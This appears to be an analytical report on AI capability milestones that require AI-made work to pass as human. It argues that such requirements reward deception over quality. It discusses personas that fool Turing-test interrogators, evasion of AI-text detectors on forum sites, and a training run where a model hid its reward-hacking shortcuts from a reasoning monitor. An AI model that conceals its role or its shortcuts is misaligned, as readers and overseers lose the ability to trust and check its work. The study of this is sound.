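# Capability Milestones That Require AI Work to Pass as Human: How They Reward Deception and What to Use Instead

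## Milestones that require AI work to pass as human

A capability milestone is a condition that, once met, counts as showing that artificial intelligence (AI) can do a certain kind of work. Beating the best human players at Go was one; composing a song that reaches the US Top 40 is another. Many milestones depend on a gatekeeper, meaning the journal, conference, website or prize jury that accepts or rejects the work. A few also have a concealment requirement, a condition that judges not know, or not find out, that AI did the work. Metaculus' *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post*, a question on a public forecasting site, has one. A concealment requirement makes the result depend on both the quality of the work and the success of the disguise, so a developer can meet the milestone by improving either.

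### What milestones are for

A forecast about a milestone can turn out false on a particular day, whereas a forecast that AI will "soon write well" cannot. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked machine-learning researchers in 2019 when AI would write a bestselling novel, fold laundry or prove publishable theorems. They chose their new milestones partly for clear resolution criteria, which are rules that let an outsider tell whether a milestone has been reached.

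A milestone can also trigger a policy response. OpenAI grades its models by the risk they pose and applies stricter safeguards at higher grades. Metaculus lists a question on when the company will report that a model has reached particular levels for self-improvement. Laboratories also announce milestones as proof of progress, as the Japanese company Sakana AI did in 2025 when a workshop's reviewers accepted a paper by its system The AI Scientist.

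A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It gives a number, and anyone with access to the model can run it again, whereas a milestone is either met or not, often because of a single event. One Metaculus question is when an AI will score 1.5 or higher on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, with between 8 and 32 hours to work. Running the benchmark settles it. Another, *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published*, concerns NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences, and has a deadline of 2028. The answer depends on referees, authorship rules, and whether anyone submits such a paper.

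Gatekeepers nevertheless have an obvious attraction. Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that mattered, that respondents could easily understand and that the real world could plausibly settle, and they conceded that they could not always have all of this at once. Acceptance by a famous journal seems to offer the whole package. How much it proves is another matter, and depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a milestone this is

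P(milestone met | AI has the ability) ÷ P(milestone met | AI lacks the ability).

If a weak system could meet the condition by luck, disguise or persistence, the ratio falls towards 1 and an observer learns almost nothing from the event. Persistence is easy to overlook because a milestone counts the first success and ignores the rejections before it. An attempt register solves this by listing, in advance, every submission that will count as a try at the milestone, but few current milestones mention such a register.

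### Turing's imitation game

The idea of testing a machine by whether it can pass for a person goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, because he did not want to settle it by polling people on what the words mean. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by questioning them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the simpler version that most people now know, in which an interrogator has to tell one machine from one person.

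Turing hid the players to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. Artificial skin would not make a machine think any better, and he saw no sense in penalising a machine for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions". He therefore put the players in a separate room from the interrogator and had them type their answers, ideally by teleprinter, so that tone of voice would not reveal who was answering. Orchestras audition players behind a screen for a similar reason.

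The imitation game scores a machine by whether the interrogator mistakes it for the human. The game could keep the wall and the teleprinter but have the interrogator judge something else, such as whether X or Y gave the better answers. Scoring by mistaken identity compares the machine with a being that everyone agrees can think. That comparison is useful for deciding whether machines think, but much less useful for deciding whether a machine can write a good paper, since a reader can judge the paper directly.

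Turing recognized drawbacks in requiring a machine to pass as human. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. The error looks deliberate, because an instant and correct answer would suggest a machine; Turing himself remarks that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would at once give away a man pretending to be one. He also raises the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He calls this objection "very strong" and answers only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. That answer supports treating a pass as evidence of ability, but we could still conclude little from a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example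 of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which would fail when asked "Are you a machine?" however intelligent it was.

The interrogator in Turing's 1950 test knows that it is a test. So do judges in what this report calls consented blinding, who agree beforehand to assess a pool that includes AI work without being told which items are AI-made. Withholding the labels is justified because they may bring a disclosure penalty, the drop in rating that the same work suffers when it is labelled as made by AI. This penalty would distort the judges' verdict, as hearing a voice or seeing a face would have distorted the interrogator's. An editor who receives an unlabelled AI-written paper as an ordinary submission, however, has not agreed to take part in a test.

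### Reading the clauses

The wording of a milestone has up to four parts. The first is the task. The second is a quality bar, which sets how good the work must be, often by reference to a gatekeeper's standard. The third is a limit on how much people may help. The fourth is a concealment requirement, which specifies who must not know the work's provenance, meaning who or what made it and with how much human help. The last two parts are in tension, because somebody has to examine provenance closely to enforce a limit on human help, while a concealment requirement keeps the judges from examining it.

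A milestone can require concealment without saying so openly. To check, suppose the developer encloses a truthful note with the submission, disclosing to the gatekeeper or reader that AI did the work. If no work, however good, could then meet the milestone, the milestone requires concealment.

The Metaculus question about LessWrong fails this check. LessWrong is a discussion site, largely about reasoning and AI, whose moderators pick a few posts to feature, or "curate". The task is to write a post, and the quality bar is being curated. The only limit on human help is the word "AI-written", with no threshold. The question also requires concealment, since the post must be one "not revealed to have been AI-written at the time of curation". A post that disclosed its AI authorship before then would not count, however good it was.

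*Will a published research paper be revealed to have been written*, a prediction-market question with a deadline of 2025, also requires AI work to pass as human, because a paper openly labelled as AI-written leaves nothing to be "revealed". Its limit on human help is more carefully defined, since AI must have written more than 90% of the paper. But if nobody knows the exact human share, wide reporting that an AI wrote the paper is enough. The paper must appear in a reputable journal that uses ordinary peer review and charges no publication fee.

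Metaculus opened the LessWrong question in July 2022, and an early median forecast pointed to March 2025. In June 2026 the question was still open and the median stood at 4 September 2025, nine months in the past. There were only fourteen forecasters, so the median probably reflects predictions that nobody had updated. LessWrong had already told authors, in its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, not to submit unedited or lightly edited text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In March 2026 it also began requiring a label on such text. One commenter objected that several of their own popular posts would need the label, although their editing had ranged from light to heavy. The wording of the forecasting question doesn't settle whether such posts count as "AI-written". Under the new rule, an author who set out to meet the milestone would have to break the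 site's policy.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the far larger goal of building AI systems that carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. The goal specifies a task (discovery), a standard (Nobel level) and a limit on human help (autonomy), none of which requires concealment. Kitano calls the prize a "symbolic target" and says the project's value lies in machines that keep making discoveries, whether or not they win awards.

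A few paragraphs later, Kitano shifts the criterion and asks whether such a system would pass the Feigenbaum Test, a variant of Turing's game that pits the machine against an expert in a particular field. He cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of bitcoin, whom the world took seriously without learning who he was. He suggests that a developer could give an AI the persona of a scientist, complete with an ORCID iD, the identifier that journals use to tell researchers apart, and that outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell the AI from a human scientist. Kitano would consider the challenge met, for practical purposes, once somebody had to warn the Nobel committee about "any confusion on potential recipients".

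On a milder reading of that sentence, the committee knows that a machine made the discovery and is unsure whom to honour for it. But the sentence directly follows the passage on the invented scientist, and the next one imagines a detection system like the interrogation in the film *Blade Runner*, so Kitano seems to mean that the committee would mistake the machine for a human. If so, the sentence fits poorly with the rest of his proposal. He hopes for an "alternative form of scientific discovery", in which machines generate and test hypotheses exhaustively instead of following human hunches about what matters. A system that worked like this might be recognisable from its output alone, because of how many hypotheses it tried and how odd they were. It would then satisfy the mission statement without the committee ever mistaking it for a human.

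### The survey tasks

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in the early summer of 2016 to estimate when each of 32 milestones would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Several milestones used the standards of journals or music charts without requiring the work to be submitted or released, such as proving theorems "publishable" in top journals or producing a song "good enough" for the Top 40. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", and its song had to actually reach the Top 40. This made it easier to check whether the milestone had been met, but it also made the result depend on a real audience and what that audience believed about the song.

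The 2016 essay task asks for a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". The median forecast was 9.6 years, or about the start of 2026. At the time, passing a plagiarism detector meant not copying. These programs compare a text with a database of existing texts, and, as *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out, an AI essay is often an original composition with no close match in any database. A note disclosing that an AI wrote the essay would not change its similarity score. On this reading, the clause is part of the quality standard and does not require concealing AI authorship.

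AI reached that version of the task three years ahead of the median forecast, though with physics essays rather than history essays. *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (2022) reports on ten AI-generated essays that five markers graded for a university physics module. The essays averaged 71%, equal to the module average, and the plagiarism checker Turnitin matched only about 7% of their text.

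Turnitin has since added a feature that looks for AI-written text, as *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024) notes. In that paper's trial of five such tools, the best, ZeroGPT, distinguished human from AI essays with 98% accuracy. Detection remained imperfect in 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) cites a July analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that detectors rarely mislabel human writing as AI-generated but sometimes miss AI text that imitates a real author. If "plagiarism detectors" now covers these tools, the milestone requires AI to conceal its authorship, though nobody wrote that requirement into it. An original essay that earned top marks would then fail if a detector identified it as AI-written.

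The song task is more openly about imitation. It asks for a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift" or another particular artist, and the median forecast was 10.8 years, or early 2027. The 2019 survey left it out. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, brought it back in 2022 and 2023, and their chart labels it "Fake new song by specific artist". Some blinding is unavoidable because the task tests resemblance, and listeners who already know which song is by AI can't show whether they could have heard the difference. But they can agree to the test beforehand. *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight*, a market question about a well-known blogger, works this way, with readers in an experiment as judges.

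Public imitations appeared well before 2027. In 2023 an anonymous songwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI-generated vocals imitating Drake and the Weeknd. The song would fail the Top 40 task because a person wrote it, and that task requires the system itself to output the complete audio. The named-artist task has no such requirement. The Ringer's *When AI Is Making Music, Where Do the Humans Fit In?* (2023) reports music researcher Cherie Hu's view that the imitation was possible largely because Drake is predictable. If she is right, how hard the named-artist task is depends on which artist the tester picks.

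The closest evidence on skilled judges comes from prose. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study in which writing experts favoured human stories over those of an AI given simple instructions, but often favoured the AI's stories once it had trained on a real author's books. An expert who prefers a story may still recognise it as AI-written. But by 2026, AI could clearly imitate a particular author closely, which is the writing equivalent of the skill the song task was meant to test.

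### Milestones that allow or require disclosure

Other milestones use equally demanding gatekeepers but don't require secrecy. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) concerns the top fifty journals in the Scimago rankings, and in August 2025 its median forecast was September 2028. The question doesn't mention disclosure, so a secret submission and an open one would both count. An open submission has the advantage that its developer can share all the code, data, logs and proofs behind the paper so that others can check its claims, whereas a secret submitter has to withhold at least the logs, which would show that an AI did the work.

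The conference question goes further, because listing an AI as an author discloses its role. In June 2026 its 118 forecasters gave it a 63% chance. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* applies the same idea to the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most selective journals in the field. Its median forecast moved from November 2029 in August 2025 to December 2028 in June 2026. But these questions measure editorial policy as well as ability, because a venue that bars AI authors can keep the answer at "no" however good the papers become. Neither question limits human help, so an AI that did a tenth of the work could in principle be listed as a coauthor.

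Metaculus also asks when the *New York Times* will publish an article that it "claims or acknowledges is 100% written by AI". This reverses the LessWrong question by requiring disclosure and allowing no human help. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 59.3% probability that such an article would appear in 2026 or 2027. By then, newspapers had already published undisclosed AI text. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* describes an article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that circulated widely before he confirmed that he writes everything with AI. It also notes that the *New York Times* forbids using AI to draft guest essays. An unlabelled AI article that got past this rule would not meet the milestone, because the newspaper would not have acknowledged that AI wrote it.

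Milestones can limit human help much more exactly than the label "AI-written" does. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, published in a peer-reviewed journal. Besiroglu (2025) describes a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that by March 2030 AI will be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* of 2025. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt judges the papers knowing that AI wrote them. A later clarification requires novel research and rules out a paper that merely "could pass as research".

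### The milestones compared

| Milestone | Source | Quality bar | Limit on human help | Concealment requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated LessWrong post | Metaculus | Moderators feature it | "AI-written", no threshold | Yes, explicit |
| Paper later revealed as AI-written | *Will a published research paper be revealed to have been written* | Reputable peer-reviewed journal | Over 90% AI, or widely reported as AI-written | Yes, implied by "revealed" |
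| Confused Nobel committee | Kitano | Candidate for the prize | Autonomous research | Yes, on the likelier reading |
| Song like a named artist's | Grace and colleagues | Experienced listeners cannot tell it apart | None stated | Yes; consenting listeners suffice |
| Blog post like Scott Alexander's | *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight* | Readers cannot tell it apart | AI generates the post | Yes; readers in an experiment |
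| High-school history essay | Grace and colleagues | High grades, passes plagiarism detectors | None stated | Only if detectors look for AI text |
| Nobel-level discoveries by 2050 | Kitano | Worthy of the prize | Autonomous research | No |
| Paper in a top-50 journal | Metaculus | Journal publishes it | "AI-written", no threshold | No |
| Millennium Prize Problem | Metaculus | Peer-reviewed publication | "Operating independently" | No |
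| Number theory at *Annals* level | Besiroglu | Litt's judgement | No detailed guidance; $100,000 of computing | No; the judge knows |
| AI author at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR | Metaculus | Conference publishes it | None stated | No; credit discloses it |
| Program as author in the *Annals* | Metaculus | Journal publishes it | None stated | No; credit discloses it |
| *New York Times* article | Metaculus | Newspaper publishes it | 100% AI | No; disclosure compulsory |

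## How a concealment requirement rewards deception

To meet a milestone with a concealment requirement, a developer needs two things to go right. The gatekeeper has to accept the work, and nobody can notice that an AI made it. The chance of both is

P(success) = P(gatekeeper accepts the work) × P(its origin goes unnoticed).

The first factor is the chance that a gatekeeper who doesn't suspect AI accepts the work. The second is the chance that the AI's involvement goes undetected. An outsider who sees only that the work was accepted can't tell which factor was responsible.

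### Better work and better hiding

Suppose a journal would accept a system's papers 30% of the time, and somebody notices that an AI wrote them 80% of the time. The system then succeeds with probability 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06. The table compares this with other cases, all with made-up figures.

| Case | Acceptance | Detection | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Better work | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
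| Better hiding | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Flawless work, hidden no better | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Poor work, hidden well | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Flawless work, always disclosed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Comparing "better work" with "better hiding" is not quite fair, since acceptance rises by ten percentage points in the first and detection falls by sixty in the second. But hiding also helps more per point. From the starting position, raising acceptance by one point adds 0.002 to the chance of success, while lowering detection by one point adds 0.003. The gain from better work is proportional to the chance of going undetected, and the gain from better hiding is proportional to the chance of acceptance. Hiding therefore helps more per point whenever the work is more likely to be accepted than to go undetected.

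Doubling either the acceptance rate or the chance of escaping detection doubles the success rate, so a developer's choice depends on how much each can improve and how hard it is to improve. Here, most of the room for improvement is in hiding. Even a system that wrote only acceptable papers would succeed just 20% of the time if it hid no better than before, which is less than the mediocre system achieves by hiding well. Raising acceptance also requires better research, whereas lowering detection can take as little as new instructions.

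If only 5% of papers are caught, however, better work raises the chance of success from 0.285 to 0.38, while perfect hiding would raise it only to 0.30. A concealment requirement then does less damage, at least to developers who are willing to conceal. A system that always discloses still scores zero, no matter how good its work is or how often it submits.

In practice the two factors also affect each other. Some changes help with both, as when removing invented references makes a paper better and less suspicious. Others make the work worse but harder to identify as a machine's, as with Turing's machine, which had to get its sum wrong. Suppose a developer made a system's papers a little worse, so that acceptance fell from 0.30 to 0.25, and the papers then looked human enough for detection to fall from 0.80 to 0.40. The chance of success would rise from 0.06 to 0.15, making the developer two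 and a half times as likely to reach the milestone with worse papers.

### Venues that require disclosure

An author can leave out an AI's role without being deceptive when nobody asks and no rule applies. But more and more venues do ask, and there a concealment requirement can mean breaking the rules.

LessWrong is the clearest case. Its current policy defines "LLM output" to include text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. Authors must put such text in a marked block whose header names the model, or in a labelled collapsible section. The policy exempts text that a model only lightly edited, text that a person wrote after using a model for research, and code.

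None of these exemptions helps anyone trying to meet the Metaculus milestone, which requires moderators to feature an AI-written post while its origin is still unknown. The exemptions cover only prose that a person wrote, so an AI-written post still needs the label, which reveals its origin.

The policy has a few exceptions, but none offers a permitted way to meet the milestone. LessWrong bars first-time writers from using any AI text. It lets an AI agent post only if an existing human user is the primary author and vouches for the content. An agent may publish alone if it has information that is not widely known and a considered belief that releasing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. That exception waives the requirement for a human author but doesn't mention the label. In the comments under the LessWrong announcement, a moderator also suggested that authors who stood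 behind a heavily AI-edited post could write to the staff before publication and get permission to leave the label off. But the staff, who choose which posts to feature, would then know about the AI editing.

The site's reason for the rule makes the conflict worse. LessWrong treats a post as testimony, so readers assume that somebody believes what it says and could defend it if a commenter asked why they were so confident. An unlabelled AI post leads readers to trust it on that basis when no such person exists. A developer who met the milestone this way would have shown that readers trusted the post by mistake.

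Such a developer would also have to get past LessWrong's automated detector. The site announced that it would run posts by established users through the detector, reject those scoring above a threshold and lower the threshold. Moderators have also used the detector to judge compliance. They told the commenter who had objected to labelling several popular posts that those posts looked fine and had scored zero. This is a sensible way to run a website, but two authors who relied on AI equally could get different answers depending on how human the result sounded.

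The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. In July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) reported that some people were disclosing when they had no need to, while others opened low-effort AI posts by claiming to have edited them substantially. It decided to try labelling posts automatically, using scores from a commercial detector called Pangram. Under that system, authors who want to hide their use of AI have to produce text that the detector misses, because staying silent no longer avoids the label.

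The Metaculus question predates these rules by years and was presumably not meant to encourage anyone to break them. But a milestone can stay open for a decade, and disclosure rules may be introduced at any point in that time.

### Chatbot contests

Turing's test hid the players so that their appearance and voice would not sway the interrogator. In the decades since, contests to make a machine pass as human have rewarded programmers for swaying the interrogator in other ways.

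The Loebner Prize was an annual competition for programs taking a version of the Turing test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly unsubtle questions could still expose every entry at the end of the twentieth century. It was generally agreed that programmers had designed their entries to win the award for best competitor, with no thought that the same strategies would lead to a program that could pass the test. The encyclopedia cites a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber for the complaint that the competition was an embarrassment because no program could yet hold a decent five-minute conversation. An entry could still win the award for best competitor by looking more human than the others.

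In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. The figure mattered because Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Goostman's makers had given it the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. Judges could attribute strange sentences or gaps in knowledge to his age or his English, so the persona lowered what they expected of a human without improving the program's conversation.

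The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the 2014 Goostman trial was too small to show how an average interrogator would do, and that Turing was making a prediction, not setting a pass mark for his test. It also points out that a program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991. By Goostman's standard, that program had already passed the Turing test. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) notes that AI researchers mostly seemed to agree, without saying so, that the 2014 result was not very important.

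### One system, two sets of instructions

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much better experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then judged which one was human. Interrogators who were only guessing would pick the AI half the time. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

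OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played under two prompts. Both told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. One also gave it a persona, an introverted young person who follows internet culture, uses slang and doesn't claim to know much about the world. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. The persona raised the rate for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B from 38% to 56%.

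GPT-4.5 had the same training, knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so none of these can explain the 37-point gap. If anything, the persona concealed ability, since it included an instruction not to display broad knowledge. An examiner who questioned both versions about chemistry would probably have given the one with the persona a lower mark.

Interrogators rarely tested ability. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned language style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate, because a witness who didn't know something any AI should know was usually the person. Knowledge therefore counted against a machine, as skill at arithmetic did in Turing's example.

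The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human over a real person in 23% of games, and chose GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, in 21%. Some picked ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Since the two systems scored about the same, the score can't be tracking how capable they are. GPT-4o might well have scored higher with a persona, but that would support the same conclusion, because a persona wouldn't have made it more capable.

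Two earlier studies by the same researchers fit this pattern. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and that players judged mainly by language style and social or emotional traits. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), in which each participant talked to only one partner, found that people judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and actual humans 67% of the time. Style and social factors again seemed to matter more than intelligence as people usually understand it.

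A Turing test of this kind has no gatekeeper who judges the quality of the work, so it isolates the second factor in the formula. The percentages won't carry over to editors, who read manuscripts rather than question someone in a five-minute chat. If they did, the persona would raise the chance of success for papers with a 30% chance of acceptance from about 0.11 to 0.22 without changing any of their results.

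Jones and Bergen considered the objection that the prompt deserves the credit rather than the model, and called it "a distinction without a difference". They argued that developers could train the same behaviour into a model permanently, and that these systems are so flexible partly because they adapt easily to a prompt. They are right about impersonation, which does take skill, since GPT-4.5 got further with the persona than LLaMa did. But their argument is little use to someone who wants to know whether a system can write good essays or do good research, because the persona adds nothing to either.

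They also argued that tricks alone could not explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than the real person it was up against. That is a good reason to think a system needs fairly strong conversational skills to reach 50%, but it does not explain higher scores. A machine cannot actually be more human than a person, so a score of 73% must partly measure how closely the persona matched the interrogators' idea of a human.

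### Restyled papers and silent shortcuts

Even the first factor, acceptance, doesn't depend only on the quality of the work. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, took 60 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and had a language model rewrite each one, guided by an AI-written review of the paper. The process cost about 25 cents a paper and involved no human checking. AI reviewers then scored the new versions an average of 0.45 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Nearly all the combinations showed a significant increase.

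The rewrites contained no new experiments, so the reviewers were not rewarding better evidence. Most of the changes were to style, with more hedging and more emphatic wording. Baumann and colleagues found that the changes that went beyond style mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support. A defender might say that human authors also revise in response to reviews, and that the papers had simply become clearer, which counting words can't completely rule out.

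Nobody in this study was hiding an AI, and the conferences allow authors to use AI to polish their prose. Restyling may also sway human reviewers less than AI reviewers, since the two groups' scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.15). The finding therefore applies most directly to milestones that depend on a venue where AI reviews influence decisions. There, a developer could improve the odds of both acceptance and concealment by restyling the text.

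A training run at Google shows a similar effect inside a model. Developers often reward a model automatically for its solutions, and the model may learn to take shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can sometimes find evidence of a shortcut there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, that put training pressure on this written reasoning. According to the passage reproduced by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

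In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning had caused the decline in the first run. A penalty for shortcuts that appear in the reasoning can fall because the model takes fewer shortcuts or because it mentions fewer. In the first run, the model seems mainly to have mentioned fewer. This could happen without the model wanting to hide anything, since training strengthens whatever scores better.

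A concealment requirement creates the same kind of choice, because disclosed work doesn't count toward the milestone. The requirement usually influences developers, who decide where to put their effort. But if a laboratory trained a system directly to get work accepted without detection, the system itself could learn to leave out its own role. That habit would be unwelcome in real research, where colleagues need to know what the system did.

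### Longer tests and better questioners

Defenders of the Turing test can reasonably reply to much of this that five minutes with an untrained interrogator is a weak version of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a program has to survive questioning, over many trials, by someone who knows that one of the players is a machine. If a machine managed this, we would have at least some reason to think it intelligent.

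One commenter on the essay *The flawed Turing test* explains why the test's length matters. A programmer can prepare answers for an ordinary exam because it has a syllabus, but Turing's interrogator can ask anything, including how the last two questions relate to each other. The number of answers to prepare multiplies with every follow-up. A patient interrogator can also return after half an hour to something from the beginning. Stock replies and a thin cover story won't withstand this kind of questioning.

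The evidence on expert interrogators is mixed. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at spotting the AI. In 2025, they found no consistent effect of either. However, interrogators who said something strange, or tried known ways of making a chatbot abandon its instructions, did better than those who asked about the weather. Jones and Bergen suggested trying longer games, expert judges and prizes for correct answers next.

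A long test with good questioners probably leaves less room for simple tricks, and passing one would be impressive. But this helps less with milestones than it might seem. A journal editor mostly reads a finished text and can't question its author for an afternoon. Better detection also makes hiding harder, but it leaves nearly every success dependent on hiding and reduces the benefit of improving the work. If experts increase detection from 80% to 95%, raising acceptance from 0.30 to 0.40 adds 0.005 to the chance of success instead of 0.02.

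*The flawed Turing test* mainly argues that passing a Turing test is much weaker evidence of intelligence when the system was built to pass. It compares this to a school inspector who is impressed by pupils' knowledge of the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, then learns that the school has taught nothing else for three years because the principal expected those questions. A system built to catch rats that unexpectedly passed would be strong evidence of intelligence. The essay recommends varied tests that developers haven't seen. These would be harder to prepare for, but if the score still depended on passing as human, a developer could prepare a system to do that in general.

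A longer test also doesn't help a machine that refuses to lie about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turing drew conclusions only from a pass, so this is no objection to him. But forecasters and policymakers also draw conclusions when a milestone hasn't been met. If the LessWrong question is still open in 2030, some readers will conclude that AI can't write a post worth featuring, when the reason could be that every good AI post was labeled as AI-written.

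### Pantsar's community test

Pantsar, quoting the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, asks why anyone would base a criterion of intelligence on deception when they could give the machine a series of tasks. He offers a sympathetic historical explanation for Turing's choice. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson warned against reading qualities of mind into machines. Turing's paper a year later was partly a reply to Jefferson. Turing worried more that people would fail to recognise an intelligent machine, and hiding the machine helped protect it from that prejudice. That concern still applies, since a milestone that revealed every author would have to deal with the disclosure penalty. Pantsar adds that Turing probably didn't regard deception as a mark of intelligence and argued against training machines specifically to pass.

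He also discusses Susan Sterrett's reading of the original game, in which the machine, like the man it replaces, tries to pass as a woman. The man and the machine both have to pretend, which makes the comparison fairer. Milestones with a concealment requirement lack this balance. An AI that submits a post to LessWrong has to pass as human as well as write a good post, while a person only has to do the second.

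Pantsar proposes replacing the Turing test with the Community-based intelligence test. A developer introduces an AI into an existing group of people who interact regularly on a platform, and the AI passes if, after enough interactions, the group can't identify it as a computer. He adds that the test works best when developers haven't built the AI to pass it. One advantage is that weeks of ordinary dealings would reveal more than five minutes of chat. Another is that the condition on developers is meant to address the problem illustrated by the school inspector story.

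Pantsar's test removes the contest between machine and interrogator, but the machine still passes only if people fail to identify it. A machine that truthfully said it was a machine when asked would fail, however useful its contributions had been. The condition on developers would be hard to enforce once passing brought any prestige. Pantsar also prefers a natural setting in which the group, unlike Turing's interrogators, doesn't know it is taking part in a test, so its members can't give the consent that consented blinding requires.

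### When impersonation is the thing to measure

Another defence of these tests is that they are useful because they reward deception. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as an exacting measure of a model's ability to make people falsely believe it is a person. They also see it as a measure of substitutability, which is whether a system can stand in for somebody without the other party noticing. A model that can do this could take over jobs that consist of short conversations, or help criminals manipulate people and spread misinformation.

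Some tests should measure how well AI can pass as human, because that ability is what the tester needs to know about. A bank planning its defences against fraud needs to know how often customers mistake a chatbot for a member of staff. A regulator deciding whether AI systems must identify themselves needs to know whether people would notice without being told. An AI company should find out how well a new model impersonates people before releasing it.

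A test of impersonation should be labeled as one. For example, GPT-4.5's result with a persona can be accurately reported as "interrogators took it for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations," but that result doesn't support claims about the system's research or writing. A milestone meant to measure both good work and impersonation needs a separate score for each. In the table above, the system with better work and the one with poor but well-hidden work both succeed 8% of the time, and only separate scores would distinguish them.

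The participants should also have agreed to it. Jones and Bergen show that this is practical. Their interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was an AI and that their task was to find the human, and they were told they would learn who was who after each game. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published the transcripts. GPT-4.5 still fooled people, which weakens the usual excuse for testing on unsuspecting editors, that they would behave differently if they knew. The excuse has some force when the question is how often people become suspicious without a warning, but even then researchers can recruit people who agree to some deception in a study and tell them about it afterwards.

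A company that announces a successful impersonation as a milestone has a reason to make its next model better at impersonating people. If a high score on an impersonation test instead led to stricter safeguards, the company would not have that reason, though it might be tempted to make the model look less capable than it is. An outside group should therefore run the test, using prompts that bring out the model's best performance.

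## What acceptance by a journal shows: the record of hoaxes

A milestone that requires acceptance by a journal assumes that the journal can tell good work from bad. Hoaxers have tested that assumption for decades by submitting work of known quality, usually work they made worthless on purpose. Because the quality is already known, the decision to accept or reject is evidence of how well the editors judge work. Farrell (2005), in *Reverse Turing Tests*, compared such hoaxes to a Turing test run backwards, in which the conference or publisher is the one that can fail.

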